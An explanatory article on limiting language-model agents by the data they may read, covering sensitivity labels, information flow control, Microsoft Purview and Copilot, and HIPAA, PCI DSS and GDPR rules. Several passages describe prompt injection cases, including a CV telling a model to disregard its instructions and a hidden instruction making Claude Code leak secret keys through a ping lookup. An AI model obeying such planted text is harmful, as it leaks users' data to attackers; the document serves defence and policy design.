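# Data sensitivity labels and information flow control as limits on language-model agents

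## What it means to limit an agent by its data

A language-model agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until the task is finished. An organisation that uses an agent can restrict its tasks and tools. It can also restrict the agent's data by limiting which files and messages the agent may read, which of them it may combine, where a model may process them, and who may receive the output. A hospital might let an agent answer questions from published guidelines but not read patient files. A company might let an agent read internal documents provided that nothing drawn from them leaves the company.

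Organisations have long sorted documents into tiers of sensitivity, set apart legally protected data, and run software that looks for such data leaving the organisation. Computer scientists have spent decades developing methods for tracking information as a program copies and combines it, and several research groups have recently built those methods into agents. Agents make data harder to protect and track because a single agent may read text from dozens of sources, some of which strangers can write to, and a language model can treat any of that text as an instruction.

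### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. To do this, the model makes tool calls to search the mailbox, fetch the messages and write the file. A tool call is the model's request for ordinary software to read data or act on the world.

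*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The software sends the model a text containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the machine, and the user's message. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it returns a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer, and a single request can take hundreds of rounds.

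A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt and includes earlier exchanges with the user, so a file the agent opened in its second step is normally still in the context at its fortieth. When the context grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter set of items that represents the conversation so far, but this does not guarantee that a salary or a password has been removed. Codex runs on the user's machine and typically queries a model on a remote server, so opening a local file can send its contents across the network.

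### Prompt injection

A model that reads other people's text can end up following instructions in it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, illustrates this with a recruitment system. The recruiter's software prompts a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then supplies the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV instructing the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. An instruction hidden in data is called a prompt injection, and the model may obey it as if the user had given it. The candidate did not need access to the recruiter's system and only had to write a document that it would later read.

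Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by writing queries that fix in advance which part is command and which part is data, so the database engine can never run the data as a command. A language model can't enforce such a boundary, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete cure. Training a model to favour its instructions over anything in the data, or marking which passages are data, can make attacks harder. He would put more of the effort into conventional software that constrains what the system can do. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges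 should drop to those of that party. This rule limits an agent by its data, because what the agent has read determines what it may do next.

These limits also guard against an agent's own mistakes. *APPA* (2026), which presents a system for controlling what agents do with data, lists hallucination and flawed reasoning, along with prompt injection, as causes that can turn routine read access into unauthorised disclosure.

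### The operating envelope

In the recruitment example, the worst outcome is an undeserved interview. The same trick would do far more harm if the model had every other applicant's file in its context and could send email. An operating envelope specifies the conditions under which an agent may work, and it is needed because an agent that is safe in one setting can be dangerous in another.

The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers speak of an operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) repeats the usual definition, which is the set of conditions a driving system was designed for, such as geography, time of day and road features. A car that drives well on a dry motorway may be unsafe on an icy lane, even with the same software and brakes. For an agent, data is one of those conditions. An agent that can search, read and send messages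 has little private information to disclose while it reads only public web pages, though an injected instruction can still make it send something harmful. If it can also read patient files, the same three tools can reveal a diagnosis.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose an envelope for agents that detect and contain intrusions into a company's systems. It has four dimensions: the assets concerned (A), the times at which the agent may act (T), the sensitivity of the data (D) and the defensive responses it may carry out (P). Formally, the envelope is a set of permitted combinations:

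ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

An operator can therefore permit a response in a session that involves internal data and forbid the same response in one that involves trade secrets. In the worked example, the agent may handle public data, internal data and data with a low rating under ISMS-P, a Korean certification scheme. Sensitive personal data and trade secrets are outside the envelope, and a session that involves sensitive data needs explicit authorisation beforehand. Kang and colleagues apply their framework to two imagined failures, not to a working security centre, so the example shows how to write such a limit but not how well software would enforce it.

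The list of dimensions is not settled. The envelope in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) includes permitted actions, subject domains, safety properties and a level of autonomy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), lists data among the conditions that define where a financial firm's agent may work, along with use case, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure.

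The draft by Hsu and colleagues also shows how easy it is to underrate the risk of reading. It ranks actions by how hard they are to reverse and puts reading first, as the least risky, because reversibility does not apply to it. On that scale, an agent that reads with full autonomy is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The draft then qualifies the ranking by noting that the sensitivity of what an agent may access can materially raise the risk of a read-only deployment. It also leaves leakage and theft through security weaknesses out of the ranking. Reading looks much riskier once leakage is counted, since nobody can take back a record that an outsider has seen.

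*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent with a restricted scope is easier to control but far less general, and recommends the approach for straightforward jobs such as claims processing or a customer-service portal. How much a limit on data reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the task. An agent that answers questions about opening hours can do its job without patient files, but one that summarises a patient's history needs them.

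### Four questions about one file

People often confuse several different questions about what an agent may do with data. The example of a payroll file and an agent that works for the payroll manager is enough to distinguish them.

Access control determines whether an agent may read a file, based on who wants to read it. An agent commonly works with its user's permissions, so the payroll manager's agent can open a payroll file that an intern's agent cannot.

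Classification identifies what kind of data a file contains, typically by assigning the file to a tier such as "confidential". The tier is the same whoever opens the file. Classification alone doesn't permit or forbid anything, but other rules can refer to the tier.

Residency concerns where a model may process data. Reading a file with a hosted model discloses it to the company that runs the model, and sometimes to others. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports an experiment in which the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who used the secrets. Some prompts sent to US-based providers went on to Chinese AI organisations, and data from at least three providers leaked. A customer could have carefully decided which employees may read a file and still not have known about these transfers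 and leaks.

Information flow is the question of where the file and anything derived from it may go. The question covers copies of the file, but also a summary, an average salary, or a "yes" that depends on what the file contains.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the research, show that a single job can require several separate permissions. In their example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends it to a named recipient. The assistant needs access to the source to read the records, permission to disclose the inputs to any hosted service it uses, and authority to share the draft with the reviewer. Delivery has to meet conditions on the content, the recipient and the approval. Permission for one step does not establish permission for the next, so access to a document need not include authority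 to transmit it.

### Why permission to read is not enough

Suppose a payroll manager asks her agent to deal with her unanswered email. The agent has her permissions, so it can read the payroll file, read her inbox and send mail in her name. Someone outside the company has written to ask what the engineering team earns. The agent reads the message, looks up the salaries in the payroll file and replies with them. Access control correctly applied its rules in approving each step, but the salaries still left the company because nothing checked whether the recipient was allowed to see them.

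Such a leak can happen without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar case, in which Alex's agent answers his email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco has also written to Alex, and he is curious about the numbers but isn't allowed to see them yet. An agent working alone could send them to him. The paper also describes a demonstration in which an attacker opened an issue (a public post about a software project) in a public GitHub repository, asking for information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to the private repository handled the issue, and private data ended up in a public comment.

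*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that decides whether the agent should have a resource. Information flow control governs what happens to data afterwards. Software attaches restrictions to the data, keeps them attached as the agent combines it with other data, and checks them before any data leaves the system or any action takes effect.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks, one of which shows how limiting an agent's actions differs from limiting its data. An instruction hidden in a code file told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys from a settings file and then run ping, a command that tests whether a server is reachable. The agent put the secrets into the server name, and the routine look-up of that name delivered them to the attacker. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that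 could send data to unknown domains, but not for ping. A coding agent may have good reason both to read a settings file and to test a connection. All eleven attacks broke the principle of secure information flow. They were selected from known attacks, so they show a recurring weakness but not how often agents leak data in daily use.

For many jobs, the right solution is narrower permissions, so that an agent that reads outside mail has no access to payroll. But the payroll manager's work involves both, and whether a reply is safe depends on what the agent read before writing it, which a permission attached to one file cannot express. Permissions also lose detail as they pass through a system. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the software turns this into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service would accept that credential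 for a message to Bob as well as one to Alice. Withdrawing access later also helps little, because it stops future reads but does not remove what the agent has already stored.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* that the core problem is governing the flow of information, not just permissions. They would let the system redact, summarise or paraphrase information according to the people and the situation, as well as allow or deny requests. This is more flexible, but if a language model makes those judgements, an attacker can try to mislead it too. Most research on information flow control for agents aims instead for fixed checks in ordinary software, which text in the context cannot override.

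### One word, two kinds of label

Organisations and researchers mean different things by labelling data. An organisation's sensitivity label marks a file, message or container with its tier and triggers protections. These labels developed in records management and office software to show people how to handle a document. In research, software attaches labels to pieces of data and updates them as a program runs. A confidentiality label records who may learn the data, and an integrity label records whether untrusted parties may have influenced it. *SPA* (2026) traces confidentiality labels to the Bell–LaPadula model and integrity labels to the Biba model, both from classical computer security.

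The recruiter's CV shows this difference. It holds personal data, so an organisation would have reason to give it a restrictive tier. It also comes from a stranger and may contain an instruction. The tier is a reason to protect the document, but it doesn't indicate whether the text can be trusted. An agent that handles applications will have many such documents in its context, next to salaries and references that it must not reveal. Any limit on an agent's data, whichever tradition it comes from, should be judged mainly by whether it still holds when text that an attacker may have written shares the agent's context with sensitive data.

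## Classification tiers and what a sensitivity label does

A classification tier is a level on an ordered scale of sensitivity. An organisation attaches handling rules to each level so that staff don't have to decide how to treat each document individually. A typical company scale has four tiers, called Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted, though the names vary. The example in Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* has Personal, Public, General, Confidential and Highly Confidential, where General roughly corresponds to Internal. Before using tiers to limit an agent, an organisation needs to know what judgement each tier records and who made it.

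### How organisations choose a tier

A company's administrator defines the sensitivity levels, and the author of a document usually picks one. Software can also pick the level, either by detecting certain content or by applying a default. Levels vary between companies, so "Confidential" at one may correspond to "Internal" at another.

US federal agencies rate information by the harm that would follow if something went wrong. The scheme, known as FIPS 199, comes from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004); NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Impact is low if the expected effect is limited, moderate if it is serious, and high if it is severe or catastrophic. The agency rates each type of information for loss of confidentiality (unauthorised disclosure), loss of integrity (unauthorised modification or destruction)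 and loss of availability (disrupted access), and writes the security category (SC) as:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

A law enforcement body might rate its most sensitive investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. For information on a public website, confidentiality is "not applicable", but integrity and availability may still be moderate. A computer system takes the highest rating in each category among the information it holds, a rule called the high-water mark. In one of NIST's examples, a purchasing system holds contract information rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, along with routine administrative information rated low in all three. The system therefore gets the same ratings as the contract information.

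An integrity rating in FIPS 199 measures how much damage tampering would do, not whether anyone has tampered, so an attacker could have written text that has a high rating.

FIPS 199 leaves out classified national-security information, which has its own markings. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels according to the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Only the President, the Vice President and officials with designated or delegated authority may originally classify information. They must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must concern one of eight listed subjects, such as military plans or intelligence sources. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. Someone who summarises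 classified material doesn't need this authority but must carry the relevant markings into the new document, as would an agent that writes summaries.

British practice differs on both points. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) sets the tier by the likely harm and also by who is likely to want the information, and the UK Government's *Guidance 1.5* makes the person who handles the information responsible for classifying it. As Forces News' *What are the MOD's security classifications?* explains, the government cut six tiers to three in 2014 to make correct classification easier. This left a very broad bottom tier, OFFICIAL, which covers most public-sector information, from routine correspondence to material whose exposure could, in exceptional cases, threaten a life. An agent limited to OFFICIAL would still have access to a great deal that nobody wants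 disclosed, unless the rule also accounted for the extra marking "-SENSITIVE".

### What a label is

In Purview, Microsoft's set of data-protection tools, a sensitivity label is an entry in the metadata of a file or email. According to Microsoft's *Manage sensitivity labels in Office apps*, the entry includes one identifier for the organisation and another for the label. The entry is in clear text, so other software can read it, and it stays with the file when someone copies or moves it. A file or email can have only one sensitivity label from each organisation.

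An administrator can attach protections to a label, such as a watermark or encryption. A label without protections shows the tier to people and other software but doesn't stop anyone from opening the file. Encryption restricts who can open the file, and its usage rights set out who may view, edit, copy or forward the content. These rights remain in force when the file leaves the organisation, even though an outside recipient may not see the label's name.

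Administrators can also label a container, such as a SharePoint site or a team in Microsoft Teams. The label controls settings such as guest access and sharing, but Microsoft warns that items in the container don't inherit it. A file in a site marked Confidential may therefore have no label of its own. When Microsoft's assistant Copilot summarises messages from a team marked Confidential, the summary doesn't display that label.

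Labels are less dependable once data moves between vendors. A separate Microsoft product, Defender for Cloud Apps, can label and protect content in services such as Salesforce, Box and Dropbox, even if the service itself doesn't read Purview labels. An agent built into such a service might then open an unencrypted file labelled Confidential like any other. Similarly, Copilot's chat doesn't recognise labels or encryption on data that reaches it from outside sources through plugins and connectors.

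### What an assistant needs in order to read a file

Copilot can draw on files and messages in the organisation's Microsoft 365 account, and on whatever file the user has open. It can summarise encrypted content only if the user has both VIEW and EXTRACT, the usage right that allows copying text. If a user has VIEW but not EXTRACT, they can read the document, but Copilot won't summarise it and can only offer a link. Microsoft reused an existing control on copying, which makes sense because an assistant that quotes or summarises a document is copying from it.

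People can easily grant the EXTRACT right without thinking about assistants. Marking an email "Encrypt-Only" grants it, as does "Editor", the permission level that Purview selects by default when an administrator sets up encryption. Marking an email "Do Not Forward" withholds it. The person who applied the encryption always has the right. Double Key Encryption, which Microsoft intends for an organisation's most sensitive data, blocks Copilot's access completely.

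The EXTRACT check has gaps. If someone encrypts a document separately from its label and grants VIEW but not EXTRACT, Copilot's chat can still return the content. Copilot in the Edge browser can draw on an encrypted page in the active tab without EXTRACT, unless the organisation uses data loss prevention there. A label that applies no encryption never triggers the check, even if it is named "Highly Confidential". To keep Copilot away from files with such a label, an organisation needs another control, such as a data loss prevention policy that refers to the label.

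### Which label the output gets

When Copilot draws on several labelled items, it shows the user the label with the highest priority, and new content inherits that label where the application supports inheritance. Priority is the label's position in a list that the administrator orders, normally from least to most restrictive. If the destination document already has a label, the inherited one replaces it only if the inherited one has higher priority. This applies whether the old label was set by a person, an automatic rule or a default. If Copilot can't apply the inherited label, for example because the destination is read-only or the administrator hasn't made the label available to that user, it doesn't add the text.

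This works like NIST's high-water mark, and it works well if all the labels can be ranked from least to most restrictive, which may not be the case. Suppose one label lets only the personnel department open a file and another lets only the legal department do so. Someone with rights to both asks for a summary of one file of each kind. The summary can have only one label, so if the legal label has higher priority, the legal department could open a summary that contains personnel material. A higher-priority label doesn't necessarily allow fewer readers than a lower-priority one, and the two groups of readers may not overlap at all.

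Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, so text drawn from a confidential chat can end up in an unlabelled document. Companies that build their own agents have to decide for themselves how labels pass from source material to the agent's output, and Microsoft cautions that without explicit requirements each development team will handle this differently.

### The same label in different applications

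In mid-2024 Microsoft introduced a label setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices, that stops Office applications from sending a file's content to some of its online services, including Copilot. Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services* showed that Copilot's separate chat application could still find and use documents with the blocking label. Microsoft intended this. Its documentation, quoted in Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways*, stated that the content stayed available to Copilot in Teams and in browser chat. A user who saw the Copilot button greyed out in Word could therefore reasonably but wrongly conclude that Copilot had no access to the file.

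Microsoft has since extended the setting to every online service that analyses content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and its *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026) lists the change as launched. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026), people can still find files covered by the setting through search, but Copilot can't extract their content. Microsoft's description covers only files in the three Office applications, so administrators should test the chat application before relying on the block there. They can turn the setting on only through PowerShell, a command-line tool. The setting also switches off useful functions, including suggested replies in Outlook and classic Outlook's on-device check for breaches of data loss prevention rules.

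Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a Teams channel, checks that the person asking has the EXTRACT right, but not that everyone else in the channel does. It can therefore post a summary of a file to people who aren't allowed to open it. Microsoft warns the person asking of this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

### The ceiling rule

The simplest way to use tiers in an agent's operating envelope is to set a ceiling, such as "nothing above Internal". The agent may read an item x only if:

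tier(x) ≤ Internal

Ordinary software can compare an item's label with the agent's ceiling before the item enters the context. An instruction hidden in an email may cause the model to request the payroll file, but if the file is marked Confidential, above the ceiling, the software blocks the request regardless of the model's output. The ceiling does not stop the same instruction from causing the model to send Internal documents to a stranger. It also does not keep the instruction out of the context, because a public web page or an unsolicited email may well belong to the lowest tier.

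Even as a rule about reading, the ceiling depends on correct labels. The software can't compare a file with the ceiling if the file has no label. If it lets unlabelled files through, the agent can read any sensitive document that nobody has labelled. If it blocks them, the agent loses access to chats, web pages and much of the older archive. Copilot also can't access another organisation's labels, so a business partner's Confidential contract may look unlabelled. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* advises organisations to label content before Copilot reads it. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026) describes newly announced protections that inspect the content itself and so depend less on complete labelling. Most of the new features are due in preview from January 2027.

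A company can fill the gaps by giving every unlabelled document a default label. But if the default and the agent's ceiling are both Internal, the agent can read everything that nobody has assessed, and the label makes those documents look assessed. If the default is Confidential, the agent can read almost nothing until people lower the labels, which those in a hurry may do carelessly. Microsoft recommends considering a default label as a baseline, but warns that it can produce inaccurate labels without training and other controls. It gives the same warning about requiring users to choose a label, and adds that frequent prompts can frustrate them. Practitioners disagree about defaults. *You labelled your data. Now prove it means something* (Agder in the cloud, 2026), Åsne Holtklimpen's response to an argument she set off about them, asks organisations to take a document marked Confidential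 and try to share it, copy from it and ask Copilot about it. This test would show whether the label protects the document, but not whether it is the right label for that document.

A twenty-page internal project plan might contain one confidential paragraph about redundancies, but Purview allows the plan only one label. If the label is Confidential, the agent can't read the nineteen harmless pages, and if it is Internal, the agent can read about the redundancies. The US order requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and at what level, and to move a small classified part into a separate addendum whenever practicable. A company could similarly keep the confidential paragraph in a separate file. Authors would have to do this consistently, but it requires no new software and lets the ceiling work as intended.

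Aggregation is a harder problem, because several facts can each be harmless and yet be sensitive together. Suppose an internal calendar shows that the finance director has visited Leeds four times, an invoice names a law firm that handles acquisitions, and a room booking mentions a company based in Leeds. Anyone who sees all three can guess at a takeover. Each item is labelled Internal, and the ceiling lets each one through. The agent's summary is labelled Internal too, because the inheritance rule takes the highest input label, and a rule that does this can never produce a tier above all of its inputs.

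Governments have long recognised that combined data can be more sensitive than its parts. Under the US order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association that meets the standard for classification. The Cabinet Office notes that aggregated sets of OFFICIAL data may warrant additional controls. Both approaches rely on a person noticing what the combination reveals. An agent with search routinely combines sources on request, usually without anyone reviewing the set. A company can keep certain sources apart by giving them to different agents, or have a person check reports that draw on many files. Both measures help with combinations that someone has foreseen.

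### Whether tiers are good enough

Tiers are easy to explain, and staff can remember a handful of them. Microsoft reports that labels become noticeably less effective when users have more than five main ones. Tiers also let an organisation concentrate its effort, which is the Ministry of Justice's reason for classifying at all in its *Information classification, handling and security guide*. An auditor can check that an agent stayed within its limit by comparing the labels on the files it opened with the highest tier it was allowed. By default, a user who lowers a file's label in Purview must give a reason, which administrators can read later. Many organisations already have labels, so they can switch on this limit now. Though crude, it is valuable to organisations worried about data oversharing. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* cites a Gartner survey in which 40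 per cent of organisations had delayed Copilot by three months or more for that reason.

One objection to sensitivity labels is that people apply them badly, and often set them too high. The US Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 to address this problem, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records. Over-labelling can weaken protection even though its direct effect is to block more access. Users whose agent can't open ordinary files will press for a higher ceiling, which then also lets the agent open files that deserved their label. Better training and fewer tiers can reduce over-labelling.

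A deeper objection is that a tier records a judgement about a file and not about how the file is used. If the payroll manager's agent can read files only up to Internal, it can't do its job, but if it can read files up to Confidential, it can still send the salaries to a stranger. The payroll file's tier is correct in both cases. Labels can also go out of date. A sales figure that is confidential on Monday may be in the newspapers on Tuesday, but its label stays the same until someone changes it.

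The company could set a different ceiling for each agent, so that the payroll agent can read Confidential files and the customer-service agent only Public ones. It could also forbid the payroll agent to write to anyone outside the company. These limits prevent the leak to the stranger and may be enough for an agent with a narrow job. But the ban on outside messages also stops the agent from sending a departing employee her final payslip at her private address. To permit that message and still refuse the stranger, the software has to know whose salary is in the message and who will receive it, and the tier doesn't include that information.

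## Regulated data categories as hard exclusions

A tier records one company's judgement about a document. A regulated data category is a kind of data, such as health records or card numbers, that a company must handle according to a law or binding standard. The company can't redefine the category, and its duties often depend on facts that a tier leaves out, such as whom the data describes, who will receive it and why.

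An organisation can write a regulated data category into an agent's operating envelope as a hard exclusion, which bars the agent from ever handling the category, or as a conditional permission, which lets the agent handle it as long as the organisation meets stated duties. In an envelope like the one Kang and colleagues propose, a hard exclusion removes every permitted combination that contains the category, while a conditional permission removes only some. The main laws and standards mostly set conditions, and hard exclusions tend to come from the organisation or its model supplier.

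### US health information

The privacy regulations under HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, govern protected health information (PHI). PHI is roughly health information about an identifiable person, held by a healthcare provider, an insurer or a company working for one of them. An employer's personnel records fall outside the definition even if they mention a diagnosis, so a document's text isn't enough to determine whether HIPAA applies to it.

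A hospital may let an outside company process PHI on its behalf if the two have a business associate agreement (BAA). A company that runs a model on a hospital's prompts needs such an agreement. The regulation, reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, requires the BAA to establish the permitted and required uses and disclosures. According to *Are business associates required to restrict their uses and disclosures*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, the BAA may not authorise a use that would violate the privacy regulations if the hospital itself made it.

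The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. An agent that checks an insurance claim may need the date and the procedure, but probably not the patient's psychiatric history. J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* lists exemptions for disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, and for requests by one. Disclosures to the patient, or authorised by the patient, are also exempt. The treatment exemption does not mention a hospital's internal use of its own records, so a hospital that lets an agent search every chart still needs a reason for such broad access.

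The agent loop makes this duty harder to meet. A search may return ten records when the task needs one, and all ten normally stay in the context. If the user then asks about something else, the agent still has them, though it no longer needs any.

In January 2025 HHS proposed stricter HIPAA security requirements, and in June 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down most of a 2024 HIPAA rule on reproductive health information. Neither would turn HIPAA's conditions on using PHI with agents into a ban.

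### Payment card data

The card industry's standard, PCI DSS, binds merchants through their contracts. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published*, version 4.0.1 replaced version 4.0, which the Council scheduled for retirement at the end of 2024. The standard divides account data into cardholder data, such as the card number and the cardholder's name, and sensitive authentication data, which includes the PIN, the printed verification code and the full contents of the magnetic stripe.

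A merchant may keep cardholder data, but Requirement 3.2.1, quoted in TrustedSec's *PCI DSS payment card data retention*, limits the amount and storage time to what legal, regulatory or business needs require. Requirement 3.3.1 prohibits merchants from storing authentication data after authorisation, even in encrypted form. According to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 3.3.1*, authorisation ends when the merchant receives a response such as an approval or a decline. Authentication data may then remain briefly in working memory if there is a legitimate business need, but it must never reach permanent storage.

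Even the PCI DSS ban on authentication data covers only storage after authorisation, not handling. The PCI Security Standards Council's *For PCI DSS, can sensitive account data be stored before authorization?* confirms that PCI DSS sets no time limit for storage before authorisation, though the data must be protected. The card brands decide whether to allow such storage. Card issuers may keep authentication data after authorisation if their work requires it, and WithPCI notes that they had to encrypt it with strong cryptography after 31 March 2025.

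Suppose a hotel's AI booking agent takes payment by chat. A guest types her card number and verification code, and the agent submits them. Once the bank approves the payment, the hotel is no longer allowed to store the code, but the software has probably saved the conversation, and the model provider may have logged it too. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 3.3.1.3*, which covers PINs, lists logs, history files, trace files and memory dumps among the places to check, and an agent's transcript is a similar record.

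The guest could enter her card details on an ordinary payment page that sends the agent only a confirmation that she has paid. This would be much simpler than having the hotel try to delete the code from every copy. A hard exclusion suits this case well because the agent can book the room without seeing the code.

### Special categories in EU law

Article 9(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, looks like a hard exclusion. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* quotes the article as prohibiting the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The prohibition also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation.

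But Article 9(2) lists exceptions. A company may process such data with a person's explicit consent, for example, or to meet certain duties under employment law. A hospital may process them to provide care if the people responsible are bound by professional secrecy. An employer's agent could lawfully read a sick note to arrange sick pay, but the same exception would not let it use the note to decide whom to promote.

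In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further exception for special-category data that remain in AI systems despite efforts to keep them out. Developers or users who found such data would generally have to remove them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties.

### Export-controlled and controlled unclassified information

US export rules cover technical data about weapons and about many products with both civil and military uses. Sharing such data with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has a similar protected status. An engineering agent that posts a controlled drawing to a team channel could therefore export it without sending it abroad. Whether an export needs a licence or falls under an exemption depends partly on the recipient's nationality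 and the kind of technology. The location of the servers raises further questions about cross-border transfers.

Controlled unclassified information is unclassified information that US law or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Defence contractors may handle it on systems that meet specified security requirements, and since November 2025 the Defense Department has been phasing in contract terms that require them to show that their systems comply. A contractor can use an agent for this work, but the agent and the services it relies on must meet the same requirements.

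### What model providers allow

Model providers' terms for health data are conditional too. Google tells customers without a business associate agreement (BAA) not to use protected health information (PHI) in Workspace, its office suite. Customers with a BAA may use some of Workspace's AI features with PHI, but the agreement excludes third-party applications and add-ons. Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* sorts features into those the BAA covers, those available but not covered, and those Anthropic disables, so an administrator can't assume that staff may use every available feature with patient data.

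For Claude, Anthropic's assistant, the BAA covers chat and web search. Anthropic's published table excludes the Claude in Chrome browser extension and connectors, which link Claude to services such as Gmail and Google Calendar. A clinic that keeps patients' appointments in Google Calendar therefore can't rely on Anthropic's BAA when Claude reads them through the connector. Anthropic's HIPAA configuration for its desktop agents, Claude Code and Cowork, disables web page retrieval, screen control and the built-in browser. On Anthropic's interface for developers, however, the BAA covers screen control. A rule such as "no computer use with patient data" would therefore be redundant for the desktop agents but stricter than Anthropic's terms for the developer interface.

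OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* excludes browser use and network access for agents that work in OpenAI's cloud, as well as scheduled tasks triggered by an event in a connected app. It covers web search, which in these workspaces uses OpenAI's own index and sends no queries to outside search companies. According to *Enterprise data protection*, Microsoft supports HIPAA compliance for properly configured versions of Copilot but excludes web queries. Copilot reduces the prompt to a few words and removes the user's and organisation's identifiers before sending the query to Bing, but this wouldn't necessarily remove a patient's name.

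Many of the excluded features let an agent reach systems that the provider doesn't control. They are also useful to an attacker who wants an agent to send data out, as with the server look-up that carried secrets out of Claude Code. But the terms allocate legal responsibility, and a covered feature can still be dangerous. Anthropic's BAA covers a mode in which Claude Code skips permission prompts, and OpenAI's covers publishing a site to the public internet. Anthropic says that coverage means only that the agreement applies.

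Many exclusions also rely on staff following instructions. Anthropic's configuration by default lets an employee connect Claude to a tool through software on their own computer, although the BAA doesn't cover the connection. Anthropic asks the organisation's owners to tell members to keep PHI out of such features. Administrators can disable some of these connections, which is more reliable than reminding members.

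Providers impose a few outright exclusions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* tells business customers not to use regulated, confidential or production data in Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, and specifically names protected health information and payment card data. OpenAI's *Service terms* forbid customers from using ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images, ECG waveforms or genomic sequences, even though the product is otherwise meant for health data. One version of OpenAI's *Business terms* bars customers from sending personal information about children under 13. Read literally, that clause would stop a children's hospital from using the service for its patients, so the hospital would need to check whether its own agreement changes the term.

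Providers' terms change quickly. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (July 2026) excluded the cloud version of the Codex coding agent, but OpenAI's newer list covers it. An earlier BAA from Anthropic covered no chat products. An organisation that copies a provider's exclusions into its operating envelope needs to recheck them regularly.

### When a hard exclusion makes sense

The argument for a hard exclusion has three premises: a leak would do grave harm that is hard to undo, someone can recognise data in the category, and the agent can do its work without that data.

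Health data easily satisfies the condition about harm, since nobody can make an employer forget a diagnosis. Card data is a weaker case, because a bank can cancel a stolen card and often refunds the customer. Yet PCI DSS is stricter about a card's verification code than HIPAA is about a psychiatric history. The difference is due to the data's usefulness, not the severity of a leak. A merchant doesn't need the code once the bank has approved or declined the payment, whereas a hospital may need the history for as long as it treats the patient. The exception for card issuers follows the same logic. Exclusion can also cause harm, for example if an agent drafts a prescription without access to the patient's allergies.

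Regulated data is often hard to recognise. Card numbers have a regular format with a check digit, which helps software find them, though detection is never perfect. A calendar entry that reads "10:00, Dr Osei, Elm House" contains no medical term, but if Elm House is a cancer clinic, the entry suggests that someone may have cancer. An agent with web search could find out what Elm House is in a single tool call.

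The EU Court of Justice ruled on inferences of this kind in August 2022, in case C-184/20. The case concerned a declaration of interests that a Lithuanian executive had to file for publication online. Practical Privacy's *Special Category Edition* describes the referring court's concern that a partner's name could reveal that the executive lived with someone of the same sex. The Court held that publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data. Out-Law News (2022) reports that the ruling extends to anything that can reveal sensitive facts through comparison or deduction.

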